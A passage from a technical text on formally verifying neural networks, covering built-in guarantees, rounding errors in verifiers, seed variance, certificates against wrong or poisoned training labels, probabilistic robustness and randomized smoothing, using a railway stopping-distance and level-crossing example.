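$$h(x)=\min\big(u,\ \max(l,\ g(x))\big)$$

always lies between $l$ and $u$. The guarantee holds for every input and survives retraining, and it needs no verifier. Clipping does not make the answer right, though. If $g$ returns a stopping distance of −400 metres, the clipped network returns the shortest permitted distance, which could be far too short for that train. It is sensible to raise an alarm whenever the clipping takes effect.

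Developers can also build monotonicity into the network. If every weight on every path from the speed input to the output is zero or positive, a higher speed never lowers the value of any neuron it reaches, because ReLU never decreases as its input grows. The estimated stopping distance therefore never falls as speed rises. Using the square of a trainable number for each of these weights keeps them from becoming negative. First-layer weights on the other inputs can have either sign.

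The restriction excludes some useful functions. With ReLU neurons and no negative weights on these paths, the slope of the estimate can only stay the same or increase as speed rises. This suits stopping distances, which grow faster at higher speeds, but not a quantity that rises and then levels off. For example, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-v)$ rises with $v$ until $v=1$ and then stays constant. It never decreases, but it is excluded because the path from $v$ to the output has two negative weights. Other kinds of neuron can remove this limitation, but they make the network more complicated.

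Built-in guarantees can also be combined. For example, a monotonic network can easily be made to follow the rule that a train above 100 kilometres an hour must never get an estimate below 300 metres. At those speeds, any lower estimate is replaced with 300 metres. The result is still monotonic because the replacement only raises estimates at the higher speeds.

A network's architecture can also guarantee local robustness. If the absolute values of the weights in a weighted sum add up to at most 1, changing each input by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the sum by at most $\varepsilon$. ReLU preserves this limit, so each score of a network built from these sums and ReLUs has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the $L_\infty$ norm. If the highest score leads the next by more than $2\varepsilon$, the prediction is the same throughout a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the input, because each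 score can change by at most $\varepsilon$. Computing the certificate takes one run of the network and a subtraction, so it is practical for every new photograph.

The performance of these 1-Lipschitz networks depends on the task. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, Melis and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 40.39 per cent for SortNet, a network of this family, and 35.84 per cent for their own method. At radius 2/255, SortNet reaches 56.94 per cent and their method 65.08 per cent. Randomized smoothing also provides certificates without analysing the neurons. It bases its predictions on many randomly altered copies of the input and gives a probabilistic guarantee.

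If a requirement is simple enough, building it in is usually better than proving afterwards that the network meets it. The ACAS Xu properties show the limits of this approach. An engineer could add a rule that overrides "clear of conflict" whenever an intruder is close and on a collision course, but the rule would also have to specify which turn to advise, which is what the network was built to do.

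### Rounding errors

Many proofs treat a network's numbers as exact real numbers, but computers round them. The common 32-bit format cannot represent 100,000,001, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. A computer that evaluates 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right therefore gets 0, but it gets 1 if it subtracts 100,000,000 from itself before adding the 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

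A property proved for a network's exact formula can fail in the program that runs, because the program's floating-point arithmetic introduces numerical error. Jia and Rinard demonstrated this in *Exploiting verified neural networks via floating point numerical error* (2021). According to Le and Cao, they showed how to efficiently find counterexamples to incorrect robustness claims, and how to construct networks that exploit weaknesses in incomplete verifiers. The second result matters when the network's supplier benefits if it passes the check.

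Manino and co-authors built a benchmark of such problems in *Floating-point neural network verification at the software level* (2025). Le and Cao report that 3 per cent of verification tools' verdicts on it were wrong. The benchmark targets rounding errors, so this figure does not estimate how often verifiers are wrong in ordinary use, but a 3 per cent error rate is well above what people normally expect of a proof. In the 2025 competition, the same verification could also give different results on different hardware.

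The organisers of the 2026 competition changed their rules because of this problem. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another found a counterexample just outside the permitted inputs, and both answers would count as correct. Now the input must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output breaks the requirement without any tolerance, they accept the counterexample. If it does so only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the reference program also rounds its numbers, so running it does not establish what the exact formula would give.

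Engineers can close this gap in two ways. They can use a verifier that accounts for rounding, such as PyRAT, whose developers at the French research institute CEA-List say it does so when it runs on an ordinary processor. They can also prove a stricter bound than the requirement. If rounding can change an output by at most 0.001, a proof that $y\ge0.001$ for the exact formula ensures that the computed value is never negative. The small network has no such margin, because $y$ is exactly 0 along one edge of the square.

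Rounding is only one way that what is verified can differ from what is used. Developers usually convert a network to a standard file format before verifying it, and Cordeiro and colleagues complain that the format's documentation does not define its operations mathematically. The network's inputs may also be rescaled from metres and seconds. If someone makes a mistake in that rescaling, the proof will be correct but will cover the wrong set of trains.

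### The effect of the random seed

A number called the seed determines a network's random initial weights and the random order in which training processes the data. Training the same architecture on the same data with two different seeds therefore gives two different networks. Le and Cao trained ten small image classifiers on MNIST, changing only the seed, and stopped each when it reached 99.4 per cent test accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN for up to five minutes to try to prove local robustness around each of 100 test images.

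| Radius $\varepsilon$ | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The ten networks had almost the same ordinary accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. Comparing their accuracy would not have revealed that some had certificates for most images and others for few.

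The spread looks less extreme when expressed as a difference in radius. Between radii of 0.006 and 0.008, the mean falls by about 30 points for every 0.001. The standard deviation of 28.9 points at 0.007 is therefore roughly what one would see if the largest radius at which the verifier succeeds differed by about 0.001 between networks. A missing certificate may also mean that the verifier ran out of time, so some of the variation may reflect how easy the networks are to verify rather than how robust they are.

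Le and Cao argue that many published improvements in certified robustness are unconvincing. They surveyed eleven papers that reported gains of up to 9.85 points without confidence intervals. The spread between seeds across their own ten MNIST networks was larger than any of these gains. The comparison is not entirely fair, because those networks had ordinary training, while the surveyed papers aim to improve certified robustness. De Palma's six runs of certified training on CIFAR-10 gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of only ±0.24 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points. Certified training seems to make results far more repeatable, at least in that setting. But recent methods often differ by less than one point, so a comparison based on single runs may reflect the seed rather than the method.

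A proof about one particular network, such as a proof that the stopping-distance network is monotonic over all its inputs, is valid no matter how many other seeds the railway tried first. But if the railway trains ten camera networks and keeps the one with the most certificates on a set of test photographs, that count will tend to overstate how often the network can be certified on new ones. Le and Cao checked this by dividing their 100 images into halves. On MNIST, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.966. On a second task, recognising frost in pictures of the surface of Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.311. After choosing a network, the railway should therefore count the certificates again on photographs that played no part in the choice.

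## Guaranteeing a prediction when training records may be wrong

Engineers often know that some training records are wrong without knowing which ones. They can include this uncertainty in the requirement by stating which records may be wrong and by how much. They then try to prove that the prediction for a given input would be the same whichever of those records were wrong.

### A vote among eleven neighbours

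Suppose the level-crossing model labels a new photograph by majority vote among the 11 most similar training photographs, of which nine are labeled "person" and two "no person". Correcting any three wrong labels in the training set would not change the prediction. In the worst case, all three are among the nine, and correcting them changes the vote to 6 to 5, still for "person". Labels outside the 11 don't affect the vote. If four labels are wrong, correcting them could reverse the prediction by changing the vote to 6 to 5 for "no person".

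Let $S$ be the training set, $A$ the learning algorithm and $A(S)$ the model it produces. The noise model $\mathcal M(S)$ is the set of all training sets that might be the correct one, including $S$ itself. The requirement at an input $x$ is

$$\forall S'\in\mathcal M(S):\ A(S')(x)=A(S)(x)$$

Local robustness holds the model fixed and varies the input, whereas this requirement holds the input fixed and varies the model.

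The proof covers the worst case, so it applies to records that someone planted as well as to accidental errors. It is strict if all the errors are accidental. For example, if annotators mislabel 2 per cent of photographs at random, only about one in 21,000 groups of 11 photographs contains four or more wrong labels.

Most learning algorithms offer no such simple count, and there are too many possible training sets to try them all. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, give the example of a dataset with 1,000 women, up to 1 per cent of whom wrongly received a negative label. There are more than $10^{23}$ possible training sets in this case.

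### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no tests. Meyer and colleagues let the engineer state that up to a certain number of records are missing, mislabelled or fake. The engineer can combine these statements and restrict each to a particular group.

In one example, a decision tree learns from the records of nine job applicants and splits them only by whether the test score is at most 3. The employer rejected all four applicants at or below that score and accepted four of the five above it, so the tree accepts a new applicant who scored 7. Suppose the employer may have wrongly rejected one Black applicant. The program certifies the prediction in three steps.

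1. It replaces each proportion with a range. The one rejected applicant above 3 is Black, so the correct share of acceptances there is between 0.8 and 1.
2. It calculates a range for how well each possible question separates the two labels, and keeps every question that might be the best. Here only the original question remains.
3. It follows the new applicant through every remaining tree. The share of acceptances is always above one half, so the prediction is certain to stay the same.

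Because it uses interval arithmetic, the program is sound but not complete. The table shows the share of test predictions that the program certified when any set of labels up to the stated percentage might be wrong.

| Labels that may be wrong | Drug Consumption (1,262 training records) | COMPAS (4,629) | Adult Income (32,561) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 94.5% | 81.9% | 95.8% |
| 0.1% | 94.5% | 71.5% | 72.9% |
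| 0.2% | 94.5% | 47.8% | 70.2% |
| 0.4% | 92.1% | 20.6% | 34.8% |
| 1.0% | 7.1% | 3.0% | out of memory |

For COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, 0.2 per cent is about nine records. Allowing for mistakes in that many records left more than half the predictions without a certificate. Meyer and colleagues found altered training sets that reversed some of these predictions. Many others remained undecided, with neither a certificate nor a counterexample.

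A certified prediction can still be wrong. The COMPAS tree gets about 36 per cent of its predictions wrong. At the 0.05 per cent level, only about 18 per cent of its predictions lack a certificate, so at least about 18 per cent of all predictions must be both certified and wrong.

### Linear models

For linear regression with wrong labels, the analysis can be exact. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, use "dataset multiplicity" for the situation in which many versions of a dataset are plausible. A linear regression's prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels:

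$$\hat y=z_1y_1+z_2y_2+\dots+z_ny_n$$

The weights $z_i$ depend on the new input and the training inputs, but not on the labels. If the labels are +1 and −1 and the sign of $\hat y$ decides the class, correcting label $i$ changes the sum by $2z_iy_i$. A program finds the worst case by sorting these terms and flipping the labels that move the sum furthest toward the opposite sign.

Suppose the sum is 0.30 and its three largest terms are 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04. Flipping those labels lowers the sum to 0.14, then 0.04, then −0.04. Because the effects of the flips add up, no other choice of the same number of labels lowers the sum more. Any two labels can therefore be wrong without changing the prediction, but three wrong labels can change it. The neighbour vote is the same calculation with a weight of 1/11 for each neighbour and zero for every other record.

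Meyer and colleagues applied the method to predicting mortgage approvals, predicting whether incomes in Wisconsin were above or below $50,000, and telling handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST. With 1 per cent of labels possibly wrong, 61.3 per cent of mortgage predictions, 50.7 per cent of income predictions and 84.4 per cent of digit predictions were robust. At 2 per cent, the figures fell to 33.7, 23.3 and 60.8 per cent. The method is exact, so the other predictions can change. For 38.7 per cent of mortgage applications, some set of 1 per cent of the labels would reverse the prediction if those labels were wrong, though the set may differ between applications.

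A faster version calculates one range for each of the model's parameters and reuses them for every input. It checked 10,000 income predictions in 31 seconds, compared with 384 seconds for the exact method. However, the ranges can be far too wide. In one comparison with 2 per cent wrong labels, 80 per cent of predictions were robust, but the faster version could certify none of them.

Giving each parameter a separate range loses the connections between parameters, just as interval bounds lose those between neurons. Suppose one doubtful record makes two parameters equal to $3+e$ and $2-e$, where $e$ is between −1 and 1. A prediction that adds them is always 5, but the separate ranges, 2 to 4 and 1 to 3, give only a range of 3 to 7. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Uncertain Data*, keep symbols like $e$ throughout training. They call each possible version of the data a "possible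 world" and calculate a set of models that contains the best model for every world.

Zhu and colleagues' method also allows errors in the inputs, such as a wrong weight for a car. These errors produce products of symbols, and the method has to replace them with new, independent symbols, which loosens the bounds. Repeating ordinary training steps on such expressions can make the set of possible parameters grow forever. For ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large parameters, the method avoids this by solving directly for a set that a further training step would leave unchanged.

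Zhu and colleagues tested the symbolic method on the fuel consumption of 392 cars and the insurance charges of 1,338 people. They counted a prediction as robust if its possible values spanned less than 5 per cent of the range of labels for the cars, or 0.8 per cent for the charges. When the possible label errors were large, the symbolic method certified all the predictions, while using separate ranges failed to certify most of them. The symbolic method certified fewer predictions when the cars' weights were uncertain. The researchers think the approach would be difficult to extend beyond linear models.

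### Voting among models trained on separate data

Neural networks have no such formula, but engineers can train them so that the simple count is possible again. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training records into $k$ separate parts, train one network on each part and take a vote. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part using only the record's content, such as the sum of its pixel values. Adding or removing one record therefore changes only one part, and at most one vote. Training must also be repeatable, so they sort the records and fix the random seeds.

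If $n_1$ networks vote for the winning class and $n_2$ for the runner-up, the prediction survives

$$\Big\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\Big\rfloor$$

added or removed records, where the brackets mean rounding down. If a tie would go to the runner-up, the formula subtracts 1 before halving. With 51 networks split 39 to 12, the prediction survives 13 such changes. An altered record counts as two changes, because the old version disappears and a new one appears, so the same vote survives six altered records.

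When only the labels may be wrong, every network can learn from all the images without their labels and then use the labels from its own part of the data. This makes the networks more accurate, and each wrong label still affects only one of them. In the table, the certified number is the number of changes at which half the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Images | Networks | What may be wrong | Certified number | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote |
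|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3,000 | records added or removed | 509 | 49.5% | 93.4% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | labels | 645 | 57.7% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | records added or removed | 9 | 56.4% | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | labels | 392 | 75.8% | 89.0% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | records added or removed | 20 | 73.9% | 89.2% |
| Traffic signs | 400 | labels | 176 | 83.6% | 95.8% |

The certificate cannot exceed half the number of networks, so a large certificate requires many networks, each trained on little data. The 3,000 MNIST networks were trained on about 20 images each. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of networks from 50 to 250 reduced the certified number of added or removed records from 9 to 5, because a network trained on about 200 photographs was right only 35 per cent of the time.

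These certificates suit a few bad records better than a general noise rate. An error rate of 2 per cent in the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels would mean 1,000 wrong labels, but a certificate based on 1,000 networks can protect a prediction against at most 500.

One variation, *bagging*, trains each model on a random, possibly overlapping subset of the data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that bagging's bounds are probabilistic. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) keeps the deterministic guarantee but uses each record to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on robustness and argues that, if the conjecture is correct, both deterministic schemes come within a constant factor of that limit when they use the most data-efficient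 learner. Much larger certificates would then have to come mainly from models that learn more from fewer examples.

### Bounding every step of training

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, analyse a single network's training run instead of adding a vote. Their noise models allow up to $n$ records to be removed, replaced or altered within stated limits. Each parameter starts as a single number, and after every training step the program calculates a range containing every value the parameter could have reached under the noise model.

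1. For each record in the current batch, the program bounds the gradient, which determines how that record would adjust the parameters.
2. It combines these bounds in the worst way the noise model allows. For removals, the average gradient is highest if the $n$ records with the smallest gradients are missing.
3. It updates the range of each parameter.

When training ends, the program tries to prove that every network with parameters in the final ranges gives the same prediction. If records may have been replaced, the engineers must also limit each record's gradient during the actual training, because a replacement could have an arbitrarily large gradient.

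The ranges can widen very quickly, even with one parameter. Suppose a model learns the average of ten labels, eight of which are 1 and two 0. One label may be wrong, so the correct average $a$ is between 0.7 and 0.9. The parameter $\theta$ starts at 0, and each step moves it halfway to the average:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\tfrac12(\theta-a)$$

In reality $\theta$ approaches $a$, so its possible values never spread over more than 0.2. But interval arithmetic again treats connected quantities as independent, here the two occurrences of $\theta$. The range it computes for $\theta$ is 0.1 wide after one step, 0.25 after two and more than 11 after ten, although the true average cannot leave the interval from 0 to 1.

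The bounds can loosen in more ways for deep networks. The program chooses the worst records separately for each parameter and each batch, although in reality the same records are wrong throughout. Sosnin and colleagues found that meaningful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data. The usual loss function for tasks with many classes also gives weaker guarantees than the loss functions for regression or two-class tasks.

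The interval method typically less than doubles the training time. A more precise method writes the whole training run as one optimisation problem, which preserves the connections between parameters and steps. This problem needs a copy of every parameter for every step, and problems of this kind are NP-hard in general, so Sosnin and colleagues also describe looser linear versions and a version that analyses a few steps at a time.

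All these certificates assume that the initial parameters, order of records and training settings stay the same whichever records are wrong. If the railway chose its learning rate by comparing scores on noisy labels, it might have chosen a different rate with corrected labels, and the certificate would not cover the resulting network.

### Choosing the noise model

The noise model must include the correct training set for a certificate to show that the errors did not affect a prediction. The records alone cannot establish whether it does. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a pay gap between men and women. One engineer might assume that women's recorded salaries are up to $10,000 too low, and another that men's are up to $10,000 too high. Both assumptions describe the same gap, but they allow different training sets and can lead to different certificates.

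The choice of noise model can greatly affect how many predictions are certified as robust. In the income task, no prediction was robust when any 12 per cent of labels might be wrong. When the possible errors were limited to high incomes recorded for White people, more than 60 per cent of predictions were robust at the same level. A narrower noise model therefore gives more certificates, but the engineer needs evidence that the errors are confined to the group it specifies.

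The railway could have experts recheck 500 randomly chosen photographs. If they find 10 wrong labels, the estimated rate is 2 per cent, but the true rate could easily be 3 per cent, so any guarantee based on the estimate is statistical. If the wrong labels are mostly on dusk photographs in which annotators overlooked a person, the noise model should allow many errors among dusk photographs labelled "no person" and few elsewhere.

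Even with a correct noise model, a certified prediction can be wrong, so the railway should count how many test predictions are both certified and correct, as Levine and Feizi do. When a prediction has no certificate, Meyer and colleagues suggest that the model abstain or that a person decide. At the crossing, the controller could treat an uncertified "no person" as a possible person and slow the train. This is practical if uncertified predictions are rare, but at the certification rates of the mortgage and income models, it would slow a large share of the trains.

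## Bounding the probability of failure under random changes to an input

Local robustness requires the same prediction at every input in a ball, so a single exception makes it false. An engineer who knows how inputs tend to change can use a weaker requirement, that the prediction stay the same with high probability under a random change. Sensor noise, for example, alters every photograph a little, but it almost never produces the one pattern that would change the prediction.

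### The case against the worst case

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) argue in *Robustness of Neural Networks* that local robustness is too strong a requirement when nobody is trying to mislead the network. In practice, inputs come from some real-world distribution, and a failure at a very unlikely input may be acceptable. They also consider local robustness too weak, because it covers only the inputs that someone chose to check.

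Global robustness removes the second weakness by requiring the same prediction for any two inputs within a distance $\delta$ of each other. Hardly any useful classifier can meet this requirement. If we change a photograph of a person into one of an empty track in steps smaller than $\delta$, the prediction has to change at some step, and the inputs just before and after that step violate the requirement.

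Mangal and colleagues propose probabilistic robustness instead:

$$P_{x,x'\sim D}\big(\|h(x')-h(x)\|\le k\,\|x'-x\|\ \ \big|\ \ \|x'-x\|\le\delta\big)\ \ge\ 1-\epsilon$$

The formula requires that, when two inputs drawn from the operational distribution $D$ lie within $\delta$ of each other, their outputs differ by at most $k$ times the distance between them with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. For a classifier, the output $h(x)$ is the list of class probabilities. Suppose only speed varies in the stopping-distance network, with $\delta=1$ kilometre an hour, $k=15$ and $\epsilon=0.001$. Among pairs of trains whose speeds differ by at most 1 kilometre an hour, at least 99.9 per cent must then get estimates that differ by no more than 15 metres for each kilometre an hour of difference.

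The definition suits trains better than photographs. Two photographs drawn at random are rarely close together, and among photographs of a level crossing, most of the close pairs would show an empty track. A network could meet the requirement by being stable on those pairs, even if it were unstable on every photograph of a person.

To check the requirement, Mangal and colleagues first compute regions that contain every violating pair, then sample inside those regions to estimate the probability of a violation. The first step is sound, but they state no confidence for the estimate. They report no experiments.

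Most other methods start from one input $x$ and a noise distribution $N$, and ask for

$$P_{e\sim N}\big(h(x+e)\ne h(x)\big)\ \le\ \kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the tolerated failure probability. Because an engineer specifies $N$, this probability is well defined even when nobody knows $D$.

### Calculating the probability from linear bounds

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, reuse the linear bounds that verifiers such as CROWN already produce. Let $m(x)$ be the score of the predicted class minus the score of one other class. The verifier supplies numbers $\mu$ and $a_1,\dots,a_d$ such that, for every change $e$ of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel,

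$$m(x+e)\ \ge\ \mu+a_1e_1+\dots+a_de_d$$

In the worst case, every pixel moves in the harmful direction, and the right side falls to $\mu-\varepsilon\sum|a_i|$. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and symmetric around zero, most of the changes cancel out. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent quantities, then gives

$$P\big(m(x+e)\le0\big)\ \le\ \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\varepsilon^2\sum a_i^2}\Big)$$

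For an image of 100 × 100 pixels with $\mu=1$ and every $a_i=0.01$, the worst-case proof works only for $\varepsilon$ below 0.01. If a failure probability of 0.01 per cent is acceptable, $\varepsilon$ can be as large as 0.23, provided the same linear bound holds at that size.

For real networks it does not, because the bounds get looser as $\varepsilon$ grows. The table gives the average radius that Weng and colleagues certified for ten images.

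| Network | Worst case | Probability at least 99.99% | Probability at least 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 0.0582 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 0.0130 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0023 | 0.0026 | 0.0027 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |

The gain is 76 per cent for the first network and 11 per cent for the last. Accepting a probability as low as 5 per cent adds almost nothing, which suggests that the loose linear bounds limit the radius much more than the noise does.

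For independent noise that stays within $\varepsilon$, this is a probabilistic guarantee. The 99.99 per cent is a proved probability over the noise, derived without sampling, although the paper calls it a confidence. For Gaussian noise, the result is only approximate, because the linear bounds hold only inside the ball and the noise can fall outside it. Weng and colleagues place the edge of the ball at three standard deviations, which keeps a single pixel inside with probability 99.7 per cent. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image vary independently, the probability that they all stay inside is only about 12 per cent.

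The independence assumption matters just as much. A cloud darkens all the pixels together, so the changes don't cancel out. In the 100 × 100 example, darkening every pixel by 0.02 could lower the margin by 2, even though independent noise ten times as large is almost harmless.

Hoeffding's inequality can also be far too cautious, because it uses only the range of the noise. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance, to show that a compressed network stays close to the original. In its one-dimensional example, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the two outputs are similar enough with probability at least 0.139, and Bernstein's raises this to 0.236. Calculating the probability directly from the same linear bounds gives 0.778. Such direct calculation is easy with one input but can become difficult with thousands.

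### Splitting the input space

When a model has only a few input variables, a verifier can divide the input space into boxes and calculate the probability that an input falls in each one. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for Gaussian inputs.

1. The program starts with one large box that contains almost all of the probability.
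2. It draws samples in the box to see roughly where safe outputs turn into unsafe ones, and cuts the box along that boundary.
3. CROWN tries to prove each new box entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If it can do neither, the box remains undecided.
4. The program cuts the most probable undecided box again, and repeats this until the undecided boxes are small enough.

The probability of being safe is at least the total probability of the safe boxes and at most 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe ones. If the safe boxes hold 93 per cent and the unsafe ones 2 per cent, the probability of being safe is between 93 and 98 per cent. This is a probabilistic guarantee, because the samples influence only where the program cuts.

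The program tested nine of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks against a rule that forbids the advice "clear of conflict". Its intervals for the probability of safety were between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points wide, and each took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes to compute. One network was safe with a probability between 92.3 and 97.2 per cent, so it must break the rule at least 2.8 per cent of the time under the assumed distribution. Another was safe with a probability between 98.5 and 100 per cent, so an engineer who tolerates 1 per cent failures could neither accept nor reject it.

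The program stopped splitting a box once its probability fell below one in 100,000, so an interval 7.6 percentage points wide means more than 7,000 boxes remained undecided. That number grows quickly with the number of inputs. ACAS Xu has five inputs. For a rocket-landing controller with nine, one of the four intervals was still 65 points wide. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method still suffers from this growth in the worst case. Splitting the input space this way is impractical for a photograph, which has thousands of inputs.

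### Sampling, and failures too rare to sample

Sampling requires nothing except the ability to run the network. If the failure probability is $q$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent noisy copies is $(1-q)^n$. When none of them fails, an engineer can therefore state with confidence $1-\alpha$ that

$$q\ \le\ 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

For 100,000 copies and 99.9 per cent confidence, the limit is 0.000069. This guarantee is statistical because the limit depends on which copies were drawn, even though the engineer chose the noise distribution and knows it exactly.

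Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, complain that such statements are hard to interpret. A score for a whole model becomes the probability that an input passes a test, and the test reports with some confidence that the probability of failure is below some tolerance. They propose a single measure, "tower robustness", which they assess with a hypothesis test. The complaint is fair, but $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ limit different things. The tolerance $\kappa$ limits how often noise changes the prediction, and $\alpha$ limits how often the sampling gives a false result. Any method that relies on sampling has to state $\alpha$, unlike analytic bounds and boxes.

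Plain sampling needs many runs when failures are rare. If one noisy copy in a hundred million fails, ten billion runs produce only about a hundred failures. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) use multi-level splitting, which approaches the failure in stages. They define a number $s(x)$ that measures how close an input is to failing and reaches zero when it fails.

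1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the noise distribution and keep the tenth with the highest $s$.
2. Copy these until there are 10,000 again, then move each copy about at random, rejecting any move that takes $s$ below the level just reached.
3. Keep the highest tenth again, and repeat until the level reaches zero.

Each stage divides the estimated probability by ten, so eight stages reach one in a hundred million. With 1,000 random moves per copy, this takes about 80 million runs of the network instead of ten billion.

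Webb and colleagues tested multi-level splitting on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A verifier had already shown that 172 of the properties were false. Plain sampling found no violation for eight of these, even with ten billion samples, while multi-level splitting found one for all 172, in about 3 seconds per property instead of 3 minutes. It also worked on an image network with about 2 million parameters.

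The method gives more detail than a true-or-false answer. Webb and colleagues tracked an MNIST network during certified training for radii up to 0.1. Its robustness to random changes of up to 0.2 improved, but its robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to fall after about 20 rounds.

When the program finds a violation, it proves that the property is false. The failure probability it reports is only an estimate, because the random moves may never reach a separate region where the network also fails. The estimates had little bias where plain sampling could check them, but it could not check the rarest failures. Plain sampling gives a weaker bound with a proved confidence level. For the eight properties whose violations it missed, it would still have given a correct upper bound on the failure probability of about 7 in ten billion, with 99.9 per cent confidence.

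Some tools average such results over many inputs. In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) sampled around 100 images from each CIFAR-10 class and measured how often a small change kept the network's confidence in that class nearly the same. Scores ranged from 99.52 per cent for cats and ships to 99.91 per cent for aeroplanes. They conclude that the aeroplane class is significantly more robust, but their error bound allows each score to be wrong by up to 5 points, far more than the 0.39-point gap between the highest and lowest scores. Their aeroplane images also showed only one type of airliner. The bound assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution and that the images are representative.

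### Randomized smoothing

In all the methods so far, the result concerns random noise only. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use random noise to obtain a guarantee against every change up to a certain size. They build a new classifier $g$ out of the network $h$:

$$g(x)=\text{the class that } h \text{ most often gives to } x+e,\qquad e\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

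The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class predicted most often across noisy copies of the image, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel. Earlier researchers proposed this method and proved that the prediction of $g$ stays the same within a certain radius of the image. Cohen and colleagues proved a larger radius, which is the largest that can be guaranteed from the frequencies of the predicted classes alone.

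Suppose $h$ classifies a fraction $p > 1/2$ of the noisy copies as "person". Changing the image by $\delta$ shifts the whole distribution of noisy copies.

1. We know nothing about $h$ except $p$, so we look for the least favourable network. It answers "person" on a share $p$ of the copies around $x$, but on as few as possible around $x+\delta$.
2. Such a network should say "person" at the points that are common around $x$ and comparatively rare around $x+\delta$. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the two densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of $\delta$. The least favourable network therefore divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$ and answers "person" on the near side.
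3. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $z$. For the share around $x$ to equal $p$, the boundary must lie $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away from $x$.
4. From $x+\delta$, the boundary is closer by $\|\delta\|_2$. The share of "person" answers is now

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

This share is above one half as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2<R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

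Every other network with the same $p$ does at least as well, so $g$ outputs "person" throughout the ball of radius $R$. Guaranteeing a larger radius would require more information about $h$, since the least favourable network's output changes just beyond $R$.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the program runs $h$ on a sample of noisy copies and uses a lower limit for $p$. Suppose the railway draws 100,000 copies with $\sigma=0.5$, and $h$ answers "person" on all of them. With 99.9 per cent confidence,

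$$p\ \ge\ 0.001^{1/100000}\approx0.99993,\qquad R\approx0.5\times3.81\approx1.9$$

This is the largest radius possible with that many copies. Even a million copies with the same answer would raise it only to about 2.2. If the model gave a different answer on 1 per cent of the 100,000 copies, the radius would fall to about 1.1.

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalizes the guarantee beyond Gaussian noise on inputs and applies it to wrong training labels.

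### A guarantee about a different classifier

The certificate covers every change shorter than 1.9, whether noise or an attacker produced it. It holds only with a stated level of confidence, because the 100,000 copies are a random sample and might by chance include too few wrong answers. The engineer generated the noise, so the result does not depend on any assumption about the photographs the camera will take. However, the program must draw the noise after the photograph is fixed, because someone who knew the draws in advance could design an image to exploit them.

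At 99.9 per cent confidence, up to one certificate in a thousand could be false, or 864 a day for a camera that takes 864,000 pictures a day. Reducing the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a billion lowers the radius in the example only slightly, from 1.9 to about 1.8.

The certificate applies to $g$, not $h$. The original network may still have an adversarial example very close to the photograph, so the railway has to use the vote in operation. A vote with fewer copies is enough for a prediction, as long as the program abstains when the result is too close. Cohen and colleagues found that the program abstained on 12 per cent of ImageNet images with 100 copies, and on 1 per cent with 10,000.

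Cohen and colleagues reported the following ImageNet results on a sample of 500 test images. Certified accuracy again counts only predictions that are both correct and certified.

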